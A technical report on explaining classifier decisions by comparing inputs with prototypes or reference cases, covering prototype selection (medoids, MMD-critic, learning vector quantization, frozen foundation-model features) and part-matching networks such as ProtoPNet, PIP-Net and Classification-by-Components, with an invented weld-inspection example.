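# Explaining a classifier's decision by comparing the input with reference cases

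## What does it mean to explain an input by comparing it with a reference case?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits, or a loan application to "likely to repay" or "likely to default". One way to explain such an assignment is to compare the input with a typical member of the class and list where the two agree and where they differ. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, have built many versions of this idea. Most machine-learning papers call the typical member a *prototype*, and others call it an *exemplar* or a *precedent*. This report uses *reference case* for all of them, whether someone picked the example from real data or constructed it. An example alone does not specify how far an input may differ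 from it, so the comparison usually uses a fuller description, made up of one or more reference cases and the expected state of each part. The literature has no settled name for that description, so this report uses the term *reference type*.

Most of these classifiers are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Engineers train it by adjusting the numbers inside the layers until the output is right for most of a large set of labelled examples. The lists between input and output are called internal vectors, and the space they lie in is the network's *latent space*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained a network that compresses an image of 784 pixels into a vector of 40 numbers. Distances between internal vectors tend to track what matters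 for the task better than distances between raw pixels do, because training shapes only the vectors.

A *similarity score* is a number that rises as a distance of this kind falls. Write $f(x)$ for the internal vector of the input and $f(r)$ for that of the reference case. The distance between them is $d = \lVert f(x) - f(r) \rVert$. One simple score is $1/(1+d)$, which equals 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

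### The four steps

With these pieces the method comes down to four steps.

1. Choose the reference type. Normally it belongs to the class that the classifier assigned.
2. Split the reference type and the input into the same components. A component is one unit of the comparison, such as a part of an image, a column of a table or a concept inside the network.
3. Measure, for each component, whether the input matches the reference type, and if not, by how much it deviates.
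4. Display the result, as a table, as pairs of image patches or in a sentence.

The first step means that a match can be unfavourable. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), an overview of explanation methods for image models, gives an example from factory inspection in which a model classes a product as defective because it has a scratch like the one in a stored scratch prototype. The reference type here describes a fault, so a closer match makes a stronger case for rejecting the product.

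Skipping the second step and showing a whole reference case often works for photographs, since people take in a picture at a glance. It works badly for a row of data with 500 columns, which a reader has to go through value by value. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make this argument in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper on tabular data, and recommend grouping columns into parts with limits on their values. In their example, a property with at least 250 square metres of floor, at most two kilometres from the centre and built in 2020 or later is one that a person would recognise as "luxury property".

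### An invented example: the accepted weld

Suppose a factory camera photographs each finished weld and a classifier accepts or rejects it. The classifier accepts one weld, and an inspector sees a table beside the result. The reference type summarises two hundred earlier welds that human inspectors passed. All the figures are made up.

| Component | Expected value | Observed value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
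| Width of the weld bead | 6.0–8.0 mm | 7.1 mm | match |
| Height of the bead above the plate | 1.0–2.5 mm | 3.1 mm | deviates (0.6 mm too high) |
| Depth of undercut (a groove melted into the plate beside the bead) | at most 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | match |
| Visible pores per 10 cm | at most 2 | 0 | match |

The inspector learns from this comparison that the weld resembles accepted welds in three respects and differs in one. She also learns the size and direction of the difference, and can check the 3.1 mm by measuring the bead with a gauge.

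She can't tell from the table why the classifier accepted a weld whose bead is too high. The classifier might divide each deviation by the width of its expected range, add up the results, and accept the weld if the total is below 0.5. The height then contributes 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and the other components contribute nothing, so the weld passes. If the rule gave height twice the weight, the total would be 0.8 and the same weld would fail, but the four rows of the table would be the same.

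The expected values also describe what passed welds usually look like, not what a welding standard demands. A written condition in such a standard is a *requirement*. Certification is a formal finding, usually by an independent body, that a product or system meets stated requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 and defines certification as "third-party attestation". According to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, and it does not in itself give a legal guarantee.

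The largest and most basic gap is that nothing in the table shows that the classifier, which received a photograph, ever computed a bead height. A separate measuring program may have produced all four rows, while the network accepted the weld for another reason, such as the lighting at this station resembling the lighting in most of its training photographs of good welds. The degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed is its *faithfulness*, and the table doesn't show how faithful this explanation is.

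### Comparisons that decide and comparisons made afterwards

For some models that last doubt has a fairly direct answer, because the model decides by making the comparison. The digit network of Li and colleagues, for example, encodes the image as a vector $z = f(x)$ and computes the squared distance $\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$ to each of 15 stored prototype vectors $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$. For each of the ten digits it then takes a weighted sum of the 15 distances, and a final step called softmax turns the ten sums into probabilities. The output therefore depends on the image only through those distances. The simplest variant, with one prototype per class and fixed weights, picks the class of the nearest prototype. The version with learned weights classified 99.22% of the test images correctly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so a model that decides by comparison can be accurate,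 at least on an easy task.

Even here, a display that shows only the nearest prototype leaves out most of the sum, because with learned weights all 15 distances affect every class. Each distance is also a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show which features made the image and the prototype similar, and people will tend to guess. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes someone who sees two red, round objects and concludes that the colour made them similar, when the model responded to the shape. Networks that match parts of an image instead of the whole leave less room for this kind of misreading.

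Even if a model doesn't reach its output by comparing cases, we can still explain the output by comparison afterwards. The usual method in the survey by Poché and colleagues is to search the training data for the examples closest to the input and present those as the explanation. Which examples are closest depends on the space in which distance is measured. If it is measured between raw inputs, the search returns the same neighbours for any classifier. Several groups have proposed using vectors from the network's last hidden layer instead, so that the neighbours depend on the model. But the model may still assign a neighbour in that space to a different class from the input, which makes the explanation confusing unless such cases are filtered out.

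Li and colleagues distrust explanations made after the fact. They argue that such an explanation needs a second round of modelling, and that it may be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting accounts of one decision, none of them correct. This warning seems right. We shouldn't treat a comparison made afterwards as correct because it is convincing, though it may still be correct.

People still make comparisons after the decision for practical reasons. Engineers have to design a network around a built-in comparison, which, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, rules out models that are already trained. The kind of built-in comparison that would best suit tabular data hardly exists. Karolczak and Stefanowski want networks that match parts of a table, but they judge that nobody has yet successfully adapted the technique from images. Today, a table of weld measurements like the invented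 one would more likely come from a comparison made afterwards.

A reader who sees "prototype-based explanation" in a product description cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the prototypes had any part in the decision, because overviews define prototype methods differently. Nguyen and colleagues treat them as built-in by definition, whereas the other two overviews also include methods that are not built in.

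Both kinds differ from two other common forms of explanation. A heatmap (or saliency map) colours the regions of an image that a method rates as most important for the output, without comparing the image with another case. A counterfactual explanation presents the closest input that the classifier would have put in a different class. It therefore helps locate the boundary between classes, whereas a reference case is meant to be typical of one class.

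### Where the idea comes from

The psychological half of the idea goes back to Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s. The traditional view held that a category is defined by a set of features that all members share and that determines membership. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested an alternative. They took six everyday categories, such as furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list the attributes of six items each. An attribute earned one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' points. The scores correlated strongly with other people's earlier ratings of how good an example each item was. On this account, chairs are typical furniture because they share so many attributes with other furniture. Further experiments in the same series found that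 typical members also share the least with other categories.

In the same lists, four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. If the class in a table like the one for the weld resembles Rosch and Mervis's categories, a member can differ from the reference type on a component or two and still belong, so the reference type is not a checklist of requirements. Some classes do have strict conditions for membership, and those need a different treatment.

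Work on explainable AI often claims more than the research on prototypes supports. In *Principles of Categorization*, her 1978 summary, Rosch used "prototypes" to mean the clearest cases of a category, as judged by people. She called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for most natural categories, and complained that readers kept mistaking her findings for a theory of how the mind processes categories. Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless credit her with the view that people classify things by comparing them with a "mental centroid", a representative example of the category that people carry in their heads. The experiments support the claims that people agree about which members of a category are typical and that they confirm the membership of typical ones faster. These findings make it plausible that a comparison with a typical case is easy to follow. They are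 not evidence that people classify by making such comparisons themselves, let alone that seeing one helps people catch a classifier's mistakes.

The engineering half of the idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's 1982 work on how people are reminded of earlier situations. By their account, the first such program was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. They describe the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse what it contains, revise the proposed solution after testing it, and retain what is likely to be useful later. Explanation by comparison mostly borrows the retrieval step and shows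 the retrieved case to a person.

PROTOS, an early system that Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter built in the 1980s, came closer than that to the component table. It ordered the cases in each category by how typical they were, and when two neighbouring cases differed in only a feature or so, it stored the difference as a link between them. Aamodt and Plaza also give the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses the diagnosis. They add that the reminder has to come from the symptoms and not, say, from the colour of the patient's hair. PROTOS gave its features explicit names, so users could check which ones two cases shared. They could not have done this with only a distance between two vectors of 40 unnamed numbers.

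## Where do the reference cases come from?

The simplest way to summarise a class is to average its members, but the average can be a poor reference case. Suppose a class has six members with one component each, and their values are 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2. The mean is 5.0, and every member is at least 2.8 away from it. An input of 5.0 would match the mean exactly, even though it resembles no member of the class. If we instead use two members, 2.0 and 8.0, as reference cases, every member is within 0.2 of one of them.

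Choosing a real member doesn't help if we keep only one. Suppose that nine members in ten have values near 2 and the rest have values near 8. The most central member has a value of about 2. If a display compares a valid input of 8.1 with that member, it shows a deviation of 6.1. The input belongs to the smaller group, which the reference type leaves out, and an inspector who sees only the display can't tell it from a faulty one.

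### Selecting real cases

The values 2.0 and 8.0 are *medoids*. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. To find $k$ of them, an algorithm called k-medoids looks for the members $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} \min_{j} \, d(x_i, p_j),$$

the sum of the distances from each training example $x_i$ to its nearest prototype. *Alike Parts* (2026), a paper on prototype explanations, treats several established selection methods as variations on this objective.

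Every example counts equally in the sum, so a small group adds little to it. If the large group is spread out, an extra prototype may lower the sum more there than in the small group. *UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Each medoid has an implicit weight, the share of the data it represents, and prototypes from minority classes tend to get low weights. The paper proposes selecting prototypes that each represent an equal share. To test this, the researchers chose prototypes without using the labels and gave each test image the class of its nearest prototype. When two of the ten handwritten digits each made up 3% or 5% of the data, their method classified those rare digits better than k-medoids did.

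Equal shares can also leave a minority without a prototype. With only two prototypes for the nine-to-one class, a prototype at 8 would have to represent half the class, and four-fifths of that half would be values near 2. Both prototypes therefore fit the data better near 2. The method can protect a minority only if there are enough prototypes to make each share about as small as the minority.

Another approach is to fix a tolerance first. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method that Bien and Tibshirani published in 2011. Each candidate prototype covers all examples within a radius $\epsilon$. The method searches for a small set of prototypes that covers most of each class and few examples of other classes. With a radius of 0.5, the six-member class needs two prototypes. Someone who knows the product may find it easier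 to say which differences are negligible than to say how many kinds of member there are. The method may leave an isolated valid case uncovered, because covering it would require another prototype.

### Showing the cases that the prototypes miss

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly.

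MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two collections of examples. It relies on a *kernel* $k(x, y)$, a similarity function that is typically 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones. For $n$ data points $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, Jitkrittum's journal-club slides of the same title (2017) give it as

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j).$$

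The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second lowers the total when the prototypes resemble many data points, and the third raises it when they resemble each other. At each step, the algorithm adds the prototype that lowers the total most.

In the nine-to-one class, if the kernel is about 1 within a group and about 0 between groups, two prototypes near 2 give a squared MMD of $0.82 - 1.80 + 1.00 = 0.02$. One prototype in each group gives a higher value, $0.82 - 1.00 + 0.50 = 0.32$, because half the prototypes would represent only a tenth of the data. MMD-critic minimizes this value, so it would choose both prototypes from the majority, and the valid cases near 8 would again look deviant.

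The criticisms can make up for this. For any example $x$, the method computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j),$$

which compares how densely the data and the prototypes occupy the region around $x$. Here $f$ is 0.1 near 8, where prototypes are missing, and −0.1 near 2, where there are too many. The method looks for examples where $f$ is far from zero in either direction, and a further term favours criticisms that differ from one another. If we ask for two, one will come from each group, so the display will include a case near 8.

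*Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), a follow-up to MMD-critic, offers a different remedy: giving the prototypes unequal weights. In the example, weights of 0.9 for a prototype at 2 and 0.1 for one at 8 reduce the discrepancy to about zero. Chanda and colleagues object that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret. That is a fair concern about the display, but the weights are also useful to the reader, since a weight of 0.1 means that about one member in ten looks like that prototype.

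On photographs of dogs, the criticisms were pictures that a person would also call unusual, such as a black-and-white photograph and pictures of dogs in motion or in costumes. Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new animal picture to one of six groups. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen pictures. They took 1.37 minutes per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 1.04 minutes with prototypes alone. The study had only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum also raises, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% is weak evidence that criticisms help.

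Medoids and MMD-critic summarise data without needing a classifier. Poché and colleagues point out that an engineer can connect these methods to a classifier by selecting the prototypes in the classifier's latent space, or by running the selected cases through it to look for weaknesses.

### Learning prototypes from mistakes

In *learning vector quantization*, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, the prototypes are points that move during training. Each prototype $w_j$ has a class label, and the classifier gives an input the label of the nearest one. For each training example $x$, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype $w$ and updates it:

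$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w + \alpha (x - w) & \text{if } w \text{ and } x \text{ have the same class} \\ w - \alpha (x - w) & \text{if they have different classes.} \end{cases}$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a small number, such as 0.1. A prototype moves towards examples of its own class and away from examples of other classes that lie closest to it.

Suppose two prototypes for the six-member class start at 4 and 6. An example at 2 moves the first to 3.8, an example at 8 moves the second to 6.2, and after many examples the prototypes settle near 2 and 8. A single prototype would keep moving back and forth around 5, so the class still needs more than one prototype even when they are learned.

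If a rival class has an example at 3.5 and the nearest prototype is the one at 2, the update pushes that prototype to 1.85. If this happens often, the prototype can end up lower than most of the members it represents. That position may help tell the two classes apart, but it exaggerates the difference between them, so a display that calls the prototype "typical" would be misleading.

A learned prototype may not match any real example. Poché and colleagues consider generated prototypes harder to interpret for this reason. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of images, addresses this by moving each learned prototype onto a patch from a real training image. The nearest-prototype rule is simple enough that we can prove how far an input can change before its predicted class changes.

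### Using the feature space of a large pre-trained network

Learning a feature space together with the prototypes takes time and labelled data. Engineers can now start from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and use its internal vectors unchanged. *IDEAL* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2025) studies how much this reduces accuracy. Its procedure has three steps.

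1. Pass all training images through the pre-trained network and store the vectors, leaving the network's weights unchanged ("frozen").
2. Within each class, group the vectors with k-means, a clustering method whose centres are averages, and keep the centres as prototypes. In most experiments there are a tenth as many prototypes as training images.
3. Give a new image the class of the nearest prototype.

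On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this method classified 95.59% of the test images correctly with a vision transformer, a fairly modern type of image network. The same network reached 98.51% after fine-tuning (further training of its weights on the task). Fine-tuning took more than four hours, against about 15 minutes for the prototypes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was wider, 79.12% against 90.29%. The method depends heavily on the quality of the feature space. With VGG-16, an older network, it reached only 75.94% on CIFAR-10, against 92.26% after fine-tuning.

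A k-means centre is an average, so no real image corresponds to it. Angelov and colleagues also tried replacing each centre with the nearest real image. This reduced accuracy with a larger vision transformer from 96.48% to 95.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.93% to 83.97% on a set of satellite images. In medicine, it may also be unethical or illegal to show one patient's scan to explain another's diagnosis.

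Freezing the network also affects what counts as similar. In a test with bird photographs, the training images of some species carried a coloured square that was absent from the test images. With k-means prototypes and the vision transformer, the frozen version scored 80.7 on F1, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false assignments, and the fine-tuned version scored 66.6. The fine-tuned network had probably learned to treat the square as a feature of the species. But with VGG-16 and real images as prototypes, the frozen version did worse, scoring 64.1 against 71.0. A frozen network may also lack the distinctions that a specialised task needs.

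Later work has applied frozen networks to medical images. *Tell me why* (2025) trains a prototype model with only 1.3 million parameters on top of a frozen network. On a set of chest X-rays, the prototype model reached an AUROC of 86.1 (50 is chance, 100 is perfect), compared with 88.4 for a linear classifier on the frozen features.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use IDEAL's setting for images of the digestive tract. They divide each image into 196 patches and compare every patch with prototypes for normal and abnormal tissue. The abnormal class combines inflammation, polyps and vascular lesions, much as the invented class combines values near 2 and 8. They keep several prototypes per class because one centre would summarise such a mixed class poorly. In their classification experiments only whole images have labels, so a healthy patch in an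 image of a diseased bowel is labelled abnormal. They acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the surroundings of a lesion.

### How many to keep

In the endoscopy study, increasing the number of prototypes per class from five to fifteen raised the AUROC from 77.8 to 84.7. Angelov and colleagues found much smaller gains on CIFAR-10 with ResNet101, another older network. Accuracy was 89.34% with five prototypes per class, 91.70% with 500 and slightly lower with 1,000. The right number depends on how varied the classes are, and developers often set it by judgement. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for prototype explanations, uses four in its worked example, a number chosen from experience.

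Adding prototypes can make an explanation less informative in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. With enough prototypes, almost any input has a close match, even if that match is a single mislabelled training image. If every training example is a prototype, a match shows only that the training set contains at least one similar example. Readers would probably learn more from a few prototypes, each shown with the share of the class it represents, plus some criticisms (examples that the prototypes represent poorly), than from the nearest of 500 prototypes.

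### Typical, ideal or borderline

A reference case can be typical, borderline or ideal. Poché and colleagues place prototypes in the dense zones of a class, but a developer who mainly wants accuracy from a small set has reason to keep borderline cases, which lie near the boundary with another class. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) bases its selection on the geometry of that boundary. An ideal case describes what a member of the class should be like, whether or not one exists.

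The choice changes the explanation of the same input. Take the weld with a bead 3.1 mm high, again with invented figures:

| Reference case | Its bead height | Displayed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Typical: the medoid of the welds that inspectors passed | 1.8 mm | 1.3 mm higher |
| Ideal: the height in the engineer's drawing | 1.5 mm | 1.6 mm higher |
| Borderline: the highest bead that an inspector has passed | 3.2 mm | 0.1 mm lower |

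The typical case makes the weld look unusual. The ideal case makes it look even worse, but nearly every accepted weld would also deviate from the drawing, so this comparison is better for judging quality than for explaining acceptance. The weld looks barely acceptable next to the borderline case, and only if the inspector was right to pass the 3.2 mm bead. An algorithm can find the typical and borderline cases in the data, but a person has to specify the ideal one.

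Whoever collects the data determines which groups it contains, and the developer picks the network, the distance, the selection method and the number of prototypes. Domain experts can fix the categories that the prototypes must represent, but none of the methods above requires this. Accuracy isn't much of a check on the developer's choices either. When Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 5,000 randomly chosen prototypes gave 98.56% accuracy and 5,000 k-means prototypes gave 98.53%. A developer could replace one set with the other with almost no change in accuracy, and users would see different reference cases beside the same photograph.

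## How does a classifier decide by matching components?

The digit network of Li and colleagues compares whole images with whole prototypes. Some of the same researchers later built ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), which compares them part by part. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to recognise 200 species of bird, some of which may differ only in the head or the wing pattern. Most later part-matching networks build on this design. In another design, Classification-by-Components, the absence of a part can also count in favour of a class.

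### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet gets from a photograph to a species in five steps.

1. An encoder (an existing image network with two small layers added on top) turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called a latent patch, and corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph.
2. The network stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all. Each is a vector of the same length as a latent patch and stands for a part, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network computes the squared distance from every prototype to each of the 49 latent patches.
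3. It converts each distance into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. For each species it takes a weighted sum of the 2,000 remaining scores. Softmax turns the 200 sums into probabilities.

For a prototype $p_j$ and latent patches $z$, the second, third and fourth steps together give

$$s_j(x) = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

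where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give scores of 0.69, 2.40 and 4.61, and an exact match gives 9.21. The score therefore rises steeply for very close matches. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 on a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. With the same $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

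In the last step, the classifier adds up the weighted scores for each species. The total for species $k$ is $\sum_j w_{kj} s_j(x)$, where $w_{kj}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for that species. In another example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a head prototype and 4.392 on a wing prototype. With weights of 1, they add 10.891 to the woodpecker's total. A reader can check each step of this arithmetic.

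The maximum in the fourth step discards the position and number of matches. A head prototype contributes the same amount whether the matching patch is at the top of the bird or at its tail, and whether one patch matches or five do. The sum also has no separate penalty for a missing part. A missing wing bar lowers the total only because the wing-bar prototype scores lower than it would if the bar were present.

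### How training pulls and pushes the prototypes

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. In the first, they adjust the encoder and the prototypes together to minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1 \, \text{Clst} + \lambda_2 \, \text{Sep}.$$

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The other two terms shape the latent space:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{j \in \text{own class}} \, \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{j \in \text{other classes}} \, \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2.$$

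The cluster term, Clst, falls when each training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation term, Sep, has a minus sign, so it falls when the nearest prototype of any other class moves away from the image's patches. Suppose an image's closest patch lies at a squared distance of 0.2 from a prototype of its own class, and the nearest prototype of another class is 0.5 away. The image then contributes 0.2 to the sum in Clst and −0.5 to the sum in Sep. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.9, the contributions fall to 0.1 and −0.9.

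During this stage, the weights in the final sum are fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. For the sparrow, the two head prototypes would give the clay-colored sparrow a score of 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and Brewer's sparrow a score of 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. If a prototype also matches images of other species, it lowers the correct species' score on those images, so training pushes the prototype towards something distinctive.

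None of these terms involves heads or wings. The training data label each photograph only with its species, so a prototype may come to represent anything that helps separate the species, including the background. Chen and colleagues found some prototypes that represented background. The patches closest to them came from a mixture of classes, so such prototypes could be removed automatically.

The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a real training image of the same class, which gives the prototype a picture that a person can look at. The replacement may also change the predictions, so the paper includes a theorem giving conditions under which it doesn't. Roughly, the prototypes must not move far, and the totals of the two leading classes must differ by at least $2m' \log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$,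 between 0 and 1, limits the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the required difference always exceeds $20 \log 2$, or about 13.9. The woodpecker's head and wing scores together total less than that, so the theorem covers only images that the network classifies by a wide margin.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues adjust only the weights of the final sum, with a penalty that pushes most of the −0.5 weights towards zero. They do this to avoid explanations of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B", which they consider less desirable.

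To display a match, they enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draw a box around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. Checking whether the box contains the pixels that produced the score requires separate tests.

### Accuracy beside an ordinary network

Chen and colleagues trained each base network with and without the prototype layer on the same cropped bird photographs. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

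| Base network | With prototypes (ProtoPNet) | Without prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The prototype layer raised the accuracy of the two oldest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong network that offers no explanation. But with the combined model, a reader has to go through 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. Both models were less accurate on uncropped photographs, where the combined model reached 80.8% and B-CNN 84.1%.

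### What the successors changed

ProtoTree (2021) replaces the final weighted sum with a decision tree that branches on how similar parts of the input are to prototypes. ProtoPool (2022) lets classes share prototypes. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and training fills each slot with one prototype from a common pool. ProtoPool also subtracts the average score over the grid from the maximum, which favours prototypes that match in only one place.

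PIP-Net, from 2023, treats each number in a latent patch as the score of one prototype, so it has no separate prototype vectors. It uses softmax to make each patch belong mostly to a single prototype. It is trained to assign two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype. Its final weights can't be negative, so only the presence of a part can count toward a class.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under common conditions, with the same base network and 7 × 7 grid. They didn't test ProtoTree. Their results on the bird photographs follow.

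| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active prototypes per image | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

PIP-Net was also the most accurate on the other three datasets. For birds and cars, all three designs were less accurate than in their original papers, by 5 to 10% for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool and by about 8% for PIP-Net. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this mainly to their smaller vectors and coarser grid. They didn't train an ordinary network for comparison, so their results rank the three designs but don't measure how much the prototypes reduce accuracy.

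The "active" column makes ProtoPNet look worse than it is, because it counts every prototype whose score is above a tenth of the highest score in the image, whatever its weight. On the bird data, 99.3% of ProtoPNet's final weights were practically zero, which leaves about 14 of the 2,000 weights for each species. PIP-Net's final layer was equally sparse and also leaves about 14 per species, so a reader following the sum for one species faces a similar number of terms in both models. The active count also depends on the task. On photographs of ten kinds of animal, ProtoPool had about three active prototypes per image and PIP-Net had 71.

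Schlinge and colleagues also changed brightness, contrast and colour slightly and added noise, blur and compression. PIP-Net's prototypes kept their locations and scores best. Prototypes did not reliably stay with one body part in any of the three models. A prototype's meaning was often easy to guess from a single photograph, but the same prototype usually covered several parts across the test set. This weakens the idea that each prototype is one component with one name.

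### When a large weight beats a close match

The weighted sum can mislead even when each match is sound. The weights in ProtoPNet and PIP-Net have no upper limit, so a poor match with a large weight can add more to the total than a close match with a small one. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a fish crow that PIP-Net classified as a common raven. The closest match was a feather pattern that correctly indicated a crow, but a hooked beak, typical of ravens, decided the outcome because it had a larger weight, even though it matched less well. The paper also reports that PIP-Net's weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so the totals for different species aren't on the same scale.

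If a display ranked the prototypes by similarity, the feather pattern would be at the top of the crow's explanation, and the reader wouldn't see why the classifier answered "raven". Ranking them by similarity times weight would show the beak, but the reader still couldn't judge whether the beak's weight was reasonable.

### Required present, required absent, irrelevant

A design from 2019 avoids unlimited weights by turning them into probabilities. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, in *Classification-by-Components*, took the idea from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who proposed that people recognise objects by breaking them down into a small set of generic parts. The network, CBC for short, learns a set of components that all classes share. For each class $c$ and each component $k$, it also learns three probabilities that add up to 1:

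- $r^+_{c,k}$, that the component must be present;
- $r^-_{c,k}$, that the component must be absent;
- $r^0_{c,k}$, that the component is irrelevant to the class.

For the digit 1, a vertical bar must be present and curves must be absent. The small stroke at the bottom is irrelevant because some people write it and others don't. Whether a component is required is represented by a number learned in training, so the classifier may use conditions that no person would have written.

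For a new input $x$, the network computes a detection probability $d_k(x)$ for each component, which is 1 when the features of the input are identical to those of the component. It then measures how well the detections agree with the class's three-way list:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k \left[ r^+_{c,k} \, d_k(x) + r^-_{c,k} \, (1 - d_k(x)) \right]}{\sum_k \left( r^+_{c,k} + r^-_{c,k} \right)}.$$

A component adds to the numerator when it is required and present, or unwanted and absent. The denominator is the total probability that the components matter. Here is the calculation for the digit 1 with three components and invented figures.

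| Component | $r^+$ | $r^-$ | $r^0$ | Detection $d$ | Contribution to the numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Curve | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 |
| Bottom stroke | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.050 |

The numerator is 1.625 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 1.80, so the class "1" gets 1.625/1.80 = 0.903. Nearly half of the numerator comes from the absence of a curve, which would have added nothing in PIP-Net. If the image contained a curve, detected with probability 0.90, the second contribution would drop to 0.080 and the result to 0.547. Removing the bottom stroke from the image would not change the result, since the two small probabilities for it are equal.

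Each row can be used directly in an explanation: the bar is present as required, the curve is absent as required, and the stroke doesn't matter. The network computes such a value separately for each class, so the values for the ten digits need not add up to 1.

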